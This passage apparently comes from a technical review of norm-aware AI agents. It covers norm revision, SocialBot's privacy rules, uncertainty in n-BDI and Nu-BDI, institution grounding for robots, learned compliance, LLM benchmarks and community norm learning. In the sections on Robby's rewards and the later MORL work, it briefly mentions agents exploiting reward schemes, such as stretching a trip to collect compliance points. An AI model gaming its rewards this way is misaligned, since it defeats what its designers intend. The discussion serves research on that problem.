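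The ranking can also produce results that somebody might regret. The Lord permits a castle to go to war only if it is under attack, while the Realm permits it whenever the king demands it. Because the Realm ranks higher, the program deletes the Lord's condition. This is the smallest change that removes the conflict, but its merit depends on whether the king should make the final decision about war. The designer settled that question when ranking the institutions.

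Institutions can also change one another's facts. Li models a dispute over data that Facebook's Irish subsidiary shared with the US National Security Agency. Under Facebook's rules, the agency is a trusted party, but EU privacy law can end the company's permission to share. Li puts such connections in a separate "bridge" institution, so each set of rules can run without the others.

This search takes a lot of computation because the number of possible repairs grows steeply with the number of conditions and variables in a rule. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, finding a minimal revision is NP-complete for norms with conditions and deadlines. Such repairs are therefore more practical before agents start than during a delivery.

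### Planning when the norms change

Lee and colleagues listed changing rules as an unsolved problem in 2013. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) leave the old norms as they are and work out which norm prevails when the agent wants to act. In their example, Karli tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After her wedding, she allows it to tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. Later, after having children, she says it must share her health conditions with them.

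When Karli has said nothing about an act, Olson and colleagues use the lenient default for ordinary acts such as walking and the strict one for sensitive acts such as sharing her data. Under the strict default, a permission can lose to a prohibition in two ways. A later prohibition cancels it if the prohibition covers everything the permission covers. A prohibition that covers only part of it takes away that part, whichever came first. Their examples show the effect:

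| What Karli says | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| "Do not share my medical records", then "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" | Tell her husband about her prescriptions, and share nothing else |
| "You must share my health conditions with my children", then "Do not share my medical records" | Share nothing, even with her children |
| "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", in either order | Share her records, but not her prescriptions with her husband |
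| "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband", in either order | Share her records unless doing so would upset him |

The second row is debatable, because Karli may have meant her later remark to apply only to strangers and assumed that the arrangement for her children still stood. Olson and colleagues accept that what people say is only evidence of what they want, and their rules favour privacy when there is doubt.

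They built these rules into SocialBot, a program that chats with users and remembers what they like. When Jan asks what Karli likes, SocialBot retrieves a plan for answering. The plan's last condition is that Karli's current norms permit telling Jan. If SocialBot can't prove this, it replies that it can't say. SocialBot checks the norms each time, so a new statement from Karli takes effect at the next question without anyone rewriting the plan or deleting an old norm.

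SocialBot gave the correct response in all 1,536 test dialogues. In one of them, a user called Plato says he likes juice and soda, forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, and then allows it to share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer. The permission came later, but it covers sharing juice preferences with anyone, while the prohibition covers sharing any drink preferences with Socrates. Neither rule's scope contains the other's, so the prohibition takes precedence where they overlap.

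The perfect score is good evidence that the program follows its rules, but weaker evidence that the rules match what people mean, because Olson and colleagues generated the dialogues from their own list of conflict types and wrote the correct answers themselves. The tests covered only one kind of act, sharing preferences, and SocialBot can't weigh one person's norms against another's.

It also treats an obligation as a permission. Karli said that the agent *must* share her health conditions with her children, but under these rules it will never do so on its own initiative. The norms can't give the agent a new plan, only stop one it already has. By contrast, an obligation from the institution can prompt the characters in Lee and colleagues' queue to make room.

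Like a deontic sensor, SocialBot's check depends on recognising what an act counts as. To obey "do not upset my husband", the agent has to know which disclosures would upset him, and Olson and colleagues assume that it has this knowledge. If it can't show that a disclosure would upset him, the prohibition doesn't apply and Karli's general permission still does. An agent that knows too little about her husband will therefore make the disclosure, despite the strict default.

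## An agent that is unsure whether a norm applies

SocialBot behaves the same whether it is 60% sure that a disclosure would upset Karli's husband or has no idea. A BDI architecture from 2014 lets an agent record how uncertain it is and take that into account. It is meant for agents whose view of the physical world is limited and not fully reliable.

*Reasoning About Constitutive Norms in BDI Agents*, by Criado, Argente, Noriega and a colleague, deals with an agent that cannot tell whether a physical act has changed the institutional state. *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, by the same four researchers, deals with an agent that cannot tell whether a norm's condition holds. Neither problem arose in the electronic fish market that Noriega designed, because every relevant act was a message that passed through the market's own software.

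### From a doubtful event to a doubtful fact

Each of the agent's beliefs carries a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. Suppose a hospital robot is carrying linen past a mobile X-ray machine. Under the hospital's rules, being past a yellow line on the floor counts as being in a restricted zone while the machine is in use. The robot's wheels have slipped, so it is only 80% sure that it has crossed the line. Glare on the warning lamp leaves it 75% sure that the machine is in use.

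Criado and colleagues multiply the two:

certainty of the institutional fact = certainty of the brute fact × certainty of the context

The robot is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% sure that it has entered a restricted zone.

Multiplying assumes that the two beliefs are independent. If the robot is 75% sure which corridor it is in, and both beliefs are true when it is right about the corridor and false when it is wrong, then the probability that both are true is 75%, but the formula gives 56%. Designers may use another formula when the beliefs are not independent.

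If the agent believes that the brute fact is false, it concludes that the institutional fact is false too. This inference is safe only if there is just one way to bring about the institutional fact. In an auction where bidders may either raise a hand or press a button, someone may have bid even if no hand is raised. If the agent has no information about the brute fact, it stays uncertain, whereas InstAL treats anything missing from its list as false.

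Counts-as rules also help the agent decide what to do. A robot that wants a ward to accept a delivery cannot edit the hospital's record, but it can infer from the rule about badges which physical event would count as acceptance. If it wants acceptance with strength 1 and is 70% sure that the nurse is on duty, it forms a desire of strength 0.7 for the badge to touch the reader.

Criado and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation in which ten random rules linked physical facts to institutional ones. The agents' perception was noisy, and they could observe each institutional fact directly only a quarter of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect tracking and 0 is no better than chance, agents that ignored the rules scored 0.23. Agents that used them scored 0.49 if they trusted their inferences over direct observation, and 0.59 if they trusted direct observation over their inferences.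 Noisier perception lowered all the scores similarly, so agents that drew more conclusions from their sensors were not more vulnerable to sensor errors. However, these agents knew the correct rule for every institutional fact, whereas a newcomer to a hospital would not.

### How a doubtful norm becomes a reason to act

Suppose that the hospital obliges any robot in a restricted zone to leave it. In the architecture, called n-BDI, the robot first calculates how relevant the norm is:

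relevance = salience × certainty that the condition holds × certainty that the norm covers the agent's role

Salience is the norm's importance in the community, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the salience is 0.75 and the robot is certain that the norm covers delivery robots, the relevance is 0.75 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.45.

The robot then compares the consequences of obeying and violating the norm. Each consequence has a probability, p, and a desirability, d, between −1 and 1:

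willingness = Σ(p × d)/Σp for obeying − Σ(p × d)/Σp for violating

Suppose that leaving would certainly keep the scan undisturbed, which the robot values at 1, and staying would certainly get the linen delivered on time, which it values at 0.2. There is no fine, and the robot doesn't care about leaving or staying in themselves, so those two actions each count as 0. The average is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for obeying and (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1 for violating, so the willingness is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. An agent ignores a norm if its willingness is at or below a fixed threshold, which Criado and colleagues set at 0.08 for their main experiment.

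Finally, the robot forms a desire to leave, with a strength of relevance × willingness = 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18.

n-BDI adds no new formulas for choosing between competing desires and their plans, which it leaves to the earlier BDI design it builds on. Suppose for simplicity that the robot follows the stronger of two desires, to leave or to deliver on time, and has no other plan for protecting scans. Its desire to leave (0.18) is weaker than its desire to deliver on time (0.2), so it carries on. It turns back once it is more than two-thirds sure that it is in a restricted zone, because 0.2/(0.75 × 0.4) = 0.67. A clearer view of the lamp could be enough to make it turn back. If the robot became 90% sure that the machine was in use, it would be 72% sure that it was in a restricted zone.

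The switching point depends heavily on how much the robot wants to be on time:

| Value of on-time delivery | Willingness to leave | Strength of desire to leave at 60% certainty | Certainty above which the robot leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 30% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.17 | 89% |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | Never |

In the last row, the robot values an undisturbed scan more than three times as highly as delivering linen on time, yet it stays even if it is certain about the zone. Each multiplication by a fraction weakens the norm, while the desire to deliver keeps its full strength.

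Averaging can also have perverse effects. Suppose the robot would pass a charger on its way out, and it values recharging at 0.15. This is an added benefit of leaving now, but it lowers the average for obeying from 0.5 to (0 + 1 + 0.15)/3 = 0.38. The robot then has to be 94% sure before it leaves, instead of 67%. Summing the consequences would avoid this problem.

### A fireman who may have to give up

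Criado and colleagues describe a fireman agent that is obliged to abort a rescue when the building becomes too risky. It is 50% sure that the building is risky, and the norm's salience is 0.64, so the relevance is 0.32. It expects a 50% chance of surviving if it leaves and a 25% chance of saving another victim if it stays, and it values both outcomes at 1. Its willingness is 0.33 − 0.2 = 0.13, and the resulting desire to leave has a strength of 0.04.

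The fireman leaves, but Criado and colleagues do not explain how a desire with a strength of 0.04 overrides its intention to continue, which has a strength of 1. The threshold test does not explain this either, because it uses only the willingness, which does not depend on how sure the fireman is about the risk. The example therefore shows how doubt weakens a desire without showing how it changes the fireman's decision.

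Their main experiment puts the fireman on a grid where a new fire starts at every step. One version of the fireman ignores the norm. Another leaves when more than 31% of the squares around it are burning, the limit that worked best in trial runs. Three n-BDI versions differ in how much they value their own survival and that of the victims:

| Fireman | Victims rescued | Fireman survives | Overall success |
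|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 100.0% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Fixed risk limit | 81.0% | 79.2% | 63.1% |
| n-BDI, values both equally | 87.8% | 76.8% | 66.8% |
| n-BDI, values itself more | 84.2% | 79.8% | 66.2% |
| n-BDI, values victims more | 99.9% | 36.5% | 36.4% |

Criado and colleagues calculate the percentage of victims relative to the average number that could be rescued, which they estimated from runs of the fireman that ignores the norm. They multiply the two rates to get overall success.

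The best n-BDI fireman beats the fixed-limit fireman by less than four percentage points. Criado and colleagues attribute the small gain to having only one fireman and expect a larger gain with a team, which they did not test. It is unclear whether graded beliefs about the norm produced the gain, because the n-BDI firemen also consider their distance from the door and the victims, while the fixed-limit fireman considers only the fire around it. A fixed rule that included those distances might do as well. All the firemen can tell without error which neighbouring squares are burning, so the degree of risk in this test reflects the vagueness of the word "risky" rather than any unreliability in the fireman's senses.

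### Nu-BDI: norms on the steps of a plan

Some norm-aware agents before *Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2012) responded to a prohibition by discarding whole plans, including harmless ways of carrying them out. In Nu-BDI, a norm can instead restrict the values that a step may take. For example, if a norm forbade robots to use corridors 3 to 5, a plan to reach the ward through corridor X would remain available for every other value of X.

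Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, develop the design further and apply it to a flood. Area 1 is at high risk. The plan is to isolate it, evacuate its people to another area, and send in emergency crews from a third. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the crews to come from areas 2 to 4. The agent simulates each way of completing the plan and calculates its utility:

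utility = base utility + norms fulfilled × fulfilment weight − norms violated × violation weight

In the example, the base utility is 0 and both weights are 1:

| People go to | Crews come from | Evacuation norm | Crew norm | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
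| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent chooses the fourth option. If that option were unavailable, four others would tie for second place, and the agent might evacuate people into the unsafe area because the crews' starting point was correct. The formula gives every norm the same violation weight, so the designer would have to use the base utilities to make some violations count more than others.

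The agent may also break a norm when a plan is valuable enough. Meneguzzi and colleagues mention rescue vehicles that might do so to reach a critically ill survivor. A designer who wants strict compliance can set the base utility and the fulfilment weight to zero and reject every plan with a negative score. The agent may then be unable to achieve some goals.

Nu-BDI's beliefs have no degrees, so someone must decide how sure the linen robot has to be before it records that it is in a restricted zone. Suppose the cut-off is 50%. The short route has a base utility of 3, a detour has 2, and a violation subtracts 2. At 49% certainty, the robot treats the norm as not in force and takes the short route. At 51%, the short route is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so the robot takes the detour. If it were carrying blood for an operation, the short route might have a base utility of 5, which would justify the violation,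 but the cut-off would still be 50%. Nu-BDI can therefore consider the stakes when deciding whether to break a norm, but not when deciding whether the norm applies.

Nu-BDI was evaluated less thoroughly than n-BDI. Meneguzzi and colleagues work through the flood scenario and prove, among other things, that a violated prohibition cannot later count as fulfilled, but they report no comparison with other agents.

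### Where the numbers come from

Meneguzzi and colleagues argue that designers would struggle to set all the probabilities and degrees of salience in a related system by Criado's group, and that the combined effect of these numbers may be unpredictable. The charger example supports this objection, since few designers would expect an extra benefit to make the robot less willing to leave. But Nu-BDI also uses numbers that someone has to set, such as how many punctual deliveries a violation is worth.

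Criado and colleagues do not explain where several of the numbers in their model come from, including how an agent turns sensor readings into degrees of belief. They assume that sanctions are certain, but allow an agent that can perceive the true probability of punishment to use it instead. They chose the compliance threshold by running 1,000 simulated rescues for each candidate value, a method that is less practical for a hospital than for a grid.

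The agent bases a norm's salience on ratings from experts. For the fireman, these could be its instructor, its station boss and the leader of its brigade. In the example, they rate the norm at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to an expert who disagrees with the rest, so it arrives at a salience of 0.64 instead of the plain average of 0.58.

This protects the agent from an eccentric adviser but also makes it slow to learn that a norm has changed. An expert rates a norm 0 to report that it has been abolished. If one expert knows of the abolition and the other two still rate the norm 0.8, the formula gives the informed expert the least weight and produces 0.69, whereas a plain average would give 0.53.

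### What the reasoning costs

The arithmetic in n-BDI takes little computation, but the agent has to work out the consequences of every norm that might apply to it. A belief held with 5% certainty can activate a norm that an agent with only yes-or-no beliefs would never consider. Criado and colleagues do not report running times.

Nu-BDI's computation goes into simulating plans. The flood plan has six versions when four areas are available besides area 1, and it would have 4,950 with a hundred, each with three steps to simulate. Meneguzzi and colleagues describe the added computation as small and suggest simulating a step only once when several versions share it, but they leave a detailed analysis to future work.

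### Too much caution, or too little

An agent that obeyed every norm that might apply would hardly move in a hospital with many signs it was unsure about. N-BDI avoids this because a doubtful norm produces only a weak desire and the agent assumes it may do anything that no norm forbids. In the fire experiment, the fireman that valued its own life more still rescued 84% of the victims, more than the fireman with the fixed limit.

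The greater danger is probably that the agent gives up norms too easily. When evidence leads it to believe that a norm has expired, the agent subtracts its certainty in that belief from the norm's relevance. The linen robot's norm has a relevance of 0.45, so the robot drops it completely once it is 45% sure that the restriction has ended, even though it thinks the restriction is more likely to still be in force. The fireman, whose norm has a relevance of 0.32, would drop its obligation if it were 32% sure that the fire was out.

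The sensible response to such doubt is often to find out more. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* (2026) lists three things a norm-aware agent should be able to do: break a norm knowingly, switch to a different plan, and adapt a plan to comply, for example by adding steps. It observes that existing work does not cover all three. The linen robot could stop and look at the lamp from another angle, or call the ward. The formulas in n-BDI and Nu-BDI assign no value to the information it would gain, so a designer who wants the robot to check has to write that step into its plans.

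## Robots that take their roles from an institution

The linen robot could infer that it was in a restricted zone only because somebody had written a rule about the yellow line. In another hospital, the boundary might be a curtain. Traffic laws for robots on a grid didn't need to cover such differences because all the robots moved in the same way, but a rule like "a buyer must pay the seller" doesn't specify which movement of which arm counts as a payment. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) keeps the norms general and lists the local facts separately, so the same institution can be used with different robots in different rooms.

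### Roles, actions, artifacts and norms

An institution in this framework consists of roles (such as buyer), actions (such as paying), artifacts (the kinds of thing that actions involve, such as a form of payment) and norms. A norm has the form

q(role, action, artifact or second role)

where q is a qualifier such as "must", "must not", "use" or "at". Some qualifiers link two of these triples. For example, the rule that buyers pay before they receive the goods is

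before((Buyer, Pay, PayForm), (Buyer, ReceiveGoods, Goods))

A further norm limits how many agents may play each role.

The domain describes the robot's surroundings. It lists the agents, the behaviours they can carry out, the physical objects, and which agent can do what with which object. The grounding connects the institution to the domain by giving agents their roles and matching actions to behaviours and artifacts to objects. It is in effect a set of counts-as rules for one room. Children playing football in a meadow do the same when they agree that two trees are the goalposts and Tom is the goalkeeper.

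### Buying a battery

In the main example, a small humanoid robot called Nao buys a battery from Sally. The grounding makes Nao the buyer and Sally the seller, and matches PayForm to cash and Goods to the battery. Giving counts as paying when the buyer does it and as handing over the goods when the seller does it.

Before any agent moves, software checks that the grounding is admissible, meaning that each role has the right number of agents and each agent can do what its role obliges it to. Nao qualifies as a buyer because the domain records that it can give cash. A wheeled robot in the same room would fail as a buyer because the domain lists nothing it can give.

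The software judges conduct by looking at a trajectory, which is a record of the domain at each moment, including who is doing what with which object. The meaning of a norm, written ⟦norm⟧, is the set of trajectories that comply with it:

- "Must" requires the behaviour to occur at least once.
- "Use" requires the behaviour to involve the right object whenever it occurs.
- "Before" requires one behaviour to come earlier than another.

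A trajectory τ adheres to the institution if τ ∈ ⟦norm⟧ for every norm. Tomic and colleagues compare two trajectories that differ only at the end:

| Moment | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Nao holds out cash | Nao holds out cash |
| 3 | Sally takes the cash | Sally takes the cash |
| 4 | Sally gives Nao the battery | Sally gives Nao the cash back |

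Trajectory A adheres to the institution. Trajectory B satisfies every "must" norm, because Sally gave something, Nao took something, and the definition of "must" does not depend on the object. But Trajectory B fails the "use" norms, which require the seller to give the battery and the buyer to receive it.

These definitions don't quite match how shops work. If Nao returned a faulty battery during the same visit, it would violate the norm on payment, because whatever a buyer gives has to be cash. The norms also don't include a price, so Nao could buy the battery with a single coin.

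### A game with one player replaced

A planner can use the same definitions to search for a trajectory that adheres to the norms, and then send the movements to the robots. Tomic and colleagues did this with a children's game in which a runner visits letters on the floor and says a word beginning with each, while a catcher gives chase. Two robots played first. The researchers then changed one entry in the grounding to let a child take over as the runner, and left the norms as they were.

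Earlier work on the equipment partly explains why the change was so small. The catching robot could not drive to a chosen spot and could only follow a tag reader across a floor fitted with radio tags, so a human runner had to wear the reader in a special shoe. The game also needed its own definition of "at", which requires a word to begin with the letter where the runner is standing. The definition of "must" stayed the same, although it requires only one word and the game requires one at every letter.

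Norms about people's comfort need more local detail. In *Towards Norm Realization in Institutions Mediating Human-Robot Societies* (Wasik, Tomic and colleagues, 2018), a leader robot guided visitors along a corridor while a follower robot accompanied them. One norm required followers to keep a comfortable distance. For each norm, somebody had to specify when it applied, which of the robot's motion settings it changed and to what values, how the robot applied them, and what counted as success. A comfortable distance meant 1.6 metres for adults and 2.2 metres for children. Another norm required followers to encourage stragglers to return, which meant approaching a lone adult to about 1 metre instead of keeping 3.2 metres away.

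In 20 runs with two visitors each, the follower kept a comfortable distance on average. It satisfied a norm about its place in the formation for only about five seconds, apparently because a safety limit of 1 metre per second prevented it from catching up. The participants rated it the least natural and least understandable of the three robots. It was the only one explicitly following social norms, but they didn't notice this. The institution had made the robot's norms explicit, but the norms and distances were still guesses about what people would like.

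### Teaching Robby to pay

A planner needs a model of what each behaviour does. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019), a robot instead learns by trial and error, and the institution supplies the reward function that a designer would otherwise have to write.

Robby is a simulated robot that has to get batteries from a shop with 13 items on sale. It must pick up the goods and then pay at the cash register. The 2018 institution required payment first, so two shops may need different norms. Robby can move, turn, pick things up, transfer money and open doors. Each action takes a single step, so Robby has to learn when and where to act, but not how to grip a battery.

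As Robby acts, software labels each norm fulfilled, violated or neutral. Robby earns 1 point when it has fulfilled every norm and loses 0.0001 points per step. An attempt ends when Robby has fulfilled every norm or taken 2,000 steps. In a simplified shop with three items, this was enough for Robby to learn to pay.

With 13 items, a single reward at the end gave Robby too little guidance. The grounding helped by reducing Robby's input. The standard input contained 162 numbers describing all the items. The abstract version had only 39, which described the objects that had a place in the institution and recorded everything else merely as present. It gave the location of the "goods", whether these were batteries or something else. In ten training runs with each input, Robby learned to shop properly only once with the standard input, but almost every time with the abstract one.

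This comparison shows that the grounding is valuable, but the two learners didn't have the same information, because a person had already told the abstract version which objects mattered.

Tomic and colleagues then required Robby to leave through the door after paying, which brought the number of norms to five. They also gave it 0.2 points as it fulfilled each norm, on top of the final point. Rewards stopped after any violation, since Robby might otherwise have learned to break one norm and collect the points for the rest. A proper purchase that takes 500 steps earns 5 × 0.2 + 1 − 0.05 = 1.95 points. If Robby takes the battery and leaves without paying, it gets 0.2 points for the battery but loses 0.2 by the end of the 2,000 steps, so it gains nothing.

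These intermediate rewards helped with both inputs. With the standard input, some runs still fell short after 4 million steps, and the abstract input again gave the best results. In a final experiment, a second robot learned to be the seller while Robby learned to be the buyer. A norm required payment and receipt to happen at the same moment, and both robots learned to comply.

### The same institution in a factory yard

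Because the abstract input refers to "goods" and not to batteries, a trained robot can work with a new grounding. When Tomic and colleagues matched Goods to a drill, Robby found the drill, took it to the register and paid, without further training. They then moved the institution to a factory yard, where a robot called Forky had to lift boxes from a conveyor belt and dispose of them in a container:

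| Institution | Shop | Factory yard |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Robby | Forky |
| GetGoods | Pick up | Lift |
| Goods | Battery | Box |
| Pay | Transfer money | Leave the box |
| PayPlace | Cash register | Container hatch |

The norms, their definitions and Robby's trained neural network carried over. A new grounding, Forky's behaviours and the simulated yard had to be written. Forky still took the box to the hatch in most attempts, although it moved at half Robby's speed and the boxes were moving too. A robot trained from scratch in the yard achieved almost nothing in 4 million steps. However, training the transferred network for another 200,000 steps in the yard didn't improve it.

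The transfer worked because the network had learned a pattern of fetching one thing and taking it to a particular place. It had learned nothing about buying, and nobody in the yard receives any money. The institution is therefore easy to reuse, but the word "Pay" does not prevent a trained network from being used in a setting it doesn't suit. Tomic and colleagues left that judgment to a human engineer.

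### When the grounding or the senses are wrong

The list of objects in Nao's shop also includes a credit card, which Nao can give and Sally can take. An engineer who thinks of cards as a form of payment might match PayForm to the card. This grounding would pass the admissibility check, and Nao would give Sally the card, take the battery and leave. The trajectory would adhere to every norm, even though Nao would have left the card with Sally.

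The admissibility check can't catch this mistake, because it tests only whether the agents can do what the grounding requires, not whether people in the community would accept the act as a payment. The 2019 experiments assume that every grounding is admissible. A learning robot with a wrong grounding would be rewarded for the wrong behaviour until it performed it reliably.

Errors in perception are just as hard to detect. If Nao's camera mistakes a receipt for a banknote, the trajectory records that Nao gave cash, and the software counts the norm as fulfilled. Unlike n-BDI, the framework has no degrees of certainty, so it records a doubtful identification the same way as a sure one.

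A sensor failure can deactivate a norm. In the corridor experiments, the distance norm applied only while the robots knew where the visitors were. If the tracking system failed, the follower would use a default formation that did not account for people, and the software would not record a violation because the norm was no longer active.

The abstract input creates another risk because it records only the presence of anything that has no place in the institution. The robot would receive much the same input for a child standing in front of the cash register as for a box of screwdrivers. The shop's norms also don't forbid bumping into people. Tomic and colleagues acknowledge that shoppers also follow general norms of this kind, but they left combining several institutions to future work.

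### Later work on rewards and grounding

Giving every norm the same reward works in Robby's shop, but not where norms conflict. Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan describe an alternative in AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025). They warn that rewarding compliance can teach an agent to waste time. For example, a car that earns points for satisfying "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" also earns points when there are no pedestrians, and may prolong its trip to collect more. Their method instead penalizes violations. It treats each norm as a separate objective, ranks the norms, and calculates how large each penalty must be.

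The test used a grid where an agent had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, with reaching the market on time ranked higher. The agent crossed one dangerous area because it had no other way to reach the market. It later did not cross another, although it could have collected more resources by doing so. Designers can also switch individual norms on and off. These are advances over Robby's rewards, but someone still has to define what counts as a dangerous area.

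Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, can now do some of this matching themselves. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models as household robots in a simulator. One set of episodes follows a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year and tests whether the robot obeys norms it was given explicitly. Across the benchmark, models tended to do worse when they had to fulfil a request within safety constraints and household rules.

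Norms are harder to follow when nobody states them. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated scenes where they could reach a goal by following a norm or breaking it, for example by using a crosswalk or cutting across the road. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. When the instructions stated the specific rule, compliance rose to 63.8%.

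Further tests with Gemini 3 Pro suggest that the difficulty lies more in grounding than in knowledge of norms:

| What Gemini 3 Pro received besides the image and the goal | Norm followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% |
| Five general norms from a database | 24.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts, with no norm | 67.1% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% |

The description worked almost as well as the rule itself, but the people who wrote it had already picked out the relevant facts, much as an engineer does when writing a grounding.

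Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model to do this picking automatically. From the image and the goal, it wrote a short note on the relevant facts and a norm that might apply. With these notes, Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rate was 50.2%, more than twice its rate without them. But the small model identified the right norm in only 67.3% of scenes, even though the images had no real sensor noise. Zhao and colleagues warn that a wrong note can misdirect the robot's next actions, and recommend that deployed systems estimate their own uncertainty and have a safe fallback.

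## Newcomers who must learn a community's norms

A household robot can know from its training data that people cross the road at crosswalks, even if it fails to apply the norm, but it cannot know in advance that residents of a particular care home line up for snacks along the left-hand wall. Because nobody has written that norm down, no engineer can list it in a grounding, and the robot has to work it out from what people do and what they object to. Normative competence is the ability to work out such norms and act on them.

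### Who decides what deserves punishment

Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, modelled a legal order like those that existed before the nation state, with no police or other central enforcer. They showed that ordinary members can deter wrongdoing by punishing it collectively. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) explain in *Normative Modules* that, in this account, a classification institution publicly sorts acts into punishable and not punishable, and members then punish offenders, for example by criticizing or excluding them. The institution may be a chief, a group of elders or a court. It can also be informal, like the shared understanding that drivers honk at a car that won't let others merge.

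Suppose ten households share a well. When a household takes extra water, it gains 5 points and each of the other nine loses 1. This is a cooperation problem because each household does better by taking extra, whatever the others do, but if all ten do it, each ends up with 5 − 9 = −4.

Now suppose that households can refuse to trade with an offender, who loses 1 point for each refusal. If six or more refuse, the offender loses more than the 5 points gained by taking extra water. But they have to object to the same acts. If three neighbours object only to drawing water after dark, three only to filling more than two buckets, and three only to jumping the queue, a household that does only one of these gains 5 points and loses 3. Many lists of punishable acts would protect the well if everyone used the same one. The households therefore have a coordination problem, which an elder can solve by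 announcing a list.

Sarkar and colleagues say such an announcement implements a correlated equilibrium, a concept from the game theorist Robert Aumann in which each agent receives a signal about what to do, and no agent can gain by doing something else while the others follow their signals. For example, a driver facing a red light could go, but the crossing traffic has a green light, and a crash would be worse than waiting. Similarly, a household that shuns neighbours for its own reasons loses trade and deters nobody.

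It could still save itself trouble by shunning nobody and leaving punishment to the others. The equilibrium holds only if something discourages this, for instance if households also shun anyone who keeps trading with offenders. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they do not examine such incentives closely.

On this account, a newcomer to the village needs to find out which list its neighbours use when they punish, but does not need to judge whether drawing water after dark is harmful.

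### Rules with no obvious use

Many of the norms a newcomer must learn have no visible purpose. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if obeying it brings nobody else a direct material benefit, and "important" if it does. By this definition, a dress code is silly and a speed limit is important. People who follow a silly rule may still care about it deeply.

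One example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep finished arrows warm. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A robot that learned arrow-making by working out what makes an arrow fly would not smoke the feathers, and so would break a norm.

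Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help members see whether their group still enforces its rules. In their model, members benefit from belonging to the group only if more than half of the members punish violations. Members learn who punishes by watching bystanders. When the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. When the rule is silly, the victim learns the same thing without risking anything.

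A member's belief about how many members punish works like a tally. A confident member might have counted the equivalent of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, and a shaken member 1.2 and 0.8. Both estimate that 60% of members punish. After meeting one more non-punisher, the confident member's estimate falls to 30/51 = 59%, but the shaken member's falls to 1.2/3 = 40%, and the group no longer seems worth staying in. If nine in ten interactions concern silly rules, the shaken member sees about ten bystanders for every one whose response matters, and is less likely to leave because of one unlucky meeting.

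The simulations ran 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. When members were shaken but the true share of punishers was 60%, about three-quarters of the groups with many silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the true share was only 40%, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner than groups with fewer.

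These benefits depend on punishers losing little to silly rules. In the model, punishers give up a small number of points in each interaction to show that they would punish. When members were already confident and this loss was 0.02 points, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (2020) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

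A robot that could not tell silly rules from important ones would wrongly expect dress codes to vary as little between communities as rules against speeding. In an emergency that left no time to obey every rule, it would relax all of them equally instead of dropping the dress code first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask what would happen if many robots joined a community and ignored its silly rules. People might then find it harder to tell whether anyone still enforced the important ones.

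### Which chieftain to follow

Sometimes several institutions claim the right to classify acts, and a newcomer has to find out which one the community follows. Sarkar and colleagues tested this in 2024 with agents running on GPT-4. They placed a newcomer in an invented farming community called Skymeadow and told it to be a good citizen. At each step, one or more chieftains announced which fruit everyone should harvest. The other villagers followed fixed scripts, harvesting a particular fruit and criticizing anyone who didn't.

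The newcomer had an added normative module, which used the language model to predict whether the community, and each chieftain, would criticize an act the newcomer was considering. An algorithm then gave more weight to the chieftains whose verdicts matched the community's. For example, every chieftain might start with a weight of 1, and each mismatch would halve it. If the villagers criticize one chieftain's recommendations three times in a row, that chieftain's weight falls to 1/8, and the newcomer follows another chieftain.

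In the first experiment, a single chieftain recommended apples and the villagers ignored the advice. The newcomer with the module almost stopped picking apples when there were five villagers, but often still obeyed the chieftain when there was only one. A comparison agent without the module kept picking many apples even though nobody else did and the villagers criticized it. In the second experiment, the villagers followed one of several chieftains. The newcomer with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the comparison agent often failed to settle on it.

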